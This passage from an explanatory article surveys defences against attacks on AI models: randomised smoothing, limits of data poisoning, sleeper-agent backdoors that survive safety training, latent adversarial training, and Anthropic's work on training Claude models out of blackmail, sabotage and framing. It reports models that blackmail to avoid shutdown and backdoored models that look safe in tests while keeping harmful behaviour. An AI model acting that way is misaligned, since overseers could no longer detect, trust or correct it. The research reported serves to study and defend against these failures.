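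A defence called *randomised smoothing* avoids the problem by altering the classifier to add noise to many copies of an input and return the most common answer. If a two-way classifier gives the same answer for 1,000 noisy copies, the $3/n$ bound implies with 95% confidence that it would give that answer for at least 99.7% of all such copies. If so, and the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, no change to the input shorter than about $2.75\sigma$ can reverse the majority. The defender needs to know how large the attacker's changes can be. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows the noise level can prepare a larger change, and that enough noise to stop it may ruin the answers to ordinary inputs.

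These constructions require the attacker to control the weights or the randomness of training. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that an attacker who can only supply labels for poisoned training examples can't achieve the same result. If training on $m$ labelled examples installs the trigger condition in the model, then the training procedure has learned that condition from $m$ examples. A defender with as many examples can learn it by running the same procedure. A condition that is too hard to learn therefore can't be installed this way.

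Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fit this. When the secret condition was easy, the attacker's and defender's success rose together as the number of examples increased. When the condition was cryptographically hard, neither did better than chance.

In the theorem, the defender has a representative set of inputs already labelled as triggers or not. In ordinary adversarial training, the adversary starts with no triggers, and finding the first may be the hardest step.

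### Planted triggers that survive training

In 2024 Hubinger and coauthors trained "sleeper agents", language models that behave normally until an ordinary trigger appears and then do something harmful. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the harmful behaviour could persist through supervised training, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they looked safe in tests while keeping the behaviour.

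If the adversary finds inputs that resemble the trigger and set off the misbehaviour by mistake, training on them removes those mistakes. A model that then misbehaves only on the exact trigger has no loss that the adversary can find. Removing the misbehaviour altogether would give the same measured loss, so the training objective does not favour it.

One way to strengthen the adversary is to let it change the model's internal state. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) tested this on five models in which other researchers had planted keyword triggers. The adversary altered the activations at four layers to bring out harmful responses, while the model was trained to prefer harmless ones despite the alterations. Ordinary preference training had little or no effect on the triggers, even when the training data included approximate versions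 of them. Adding the internal adversary worked far better in all five models.

The defenders did not know the triggers, but they knew roughly what the harmful behaviour looked like and had a separate set of harmful text to train on. The method also relies on the allowed alterations including something close to the real trigger's effect on the network's internal state. If the alterations are too small, the adversary may miss that effect, but if they are too large, it can make any model fail, including by creating internal states that no text could produce.

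### Training on cases like the test

Developers also train models on situations in which a model has behaved badly. Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models, like other companies' models, sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of removing this behaviour, using three tests that tempted the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

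They first generated thousands of similar scenarios and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses that resisted the temptation. Its average rate of misbehaviour on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When they replaced the responses with ones that also reasoned about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

However, training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes a remaining problem harder for developers to detect. Released models showed the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training. KataGo's developer similarly found that training on known attacks stopped those attacks but not new ones.

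Training data less similar to the tests worked better. In one set of conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, so the model has no opportunity to misbehave. About 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well on the tests as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the resulting model also did best on the audit's overall measure of misbehaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal: without a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the misbehaviour rate on the tests was 19%.

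In another experiment, training on documents about that statement and on stories about well-behaved AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why these methods carry over to new situations.

All of this training minimises an average loss over chosen examples and relies on the model to generalise from them, rather than searching for the worst case. The audits cover a wider range of situations than the three tests, but still a finite number. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the tests, but Kutasov and colleagues say that their audits can't rule out situations in which it would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.
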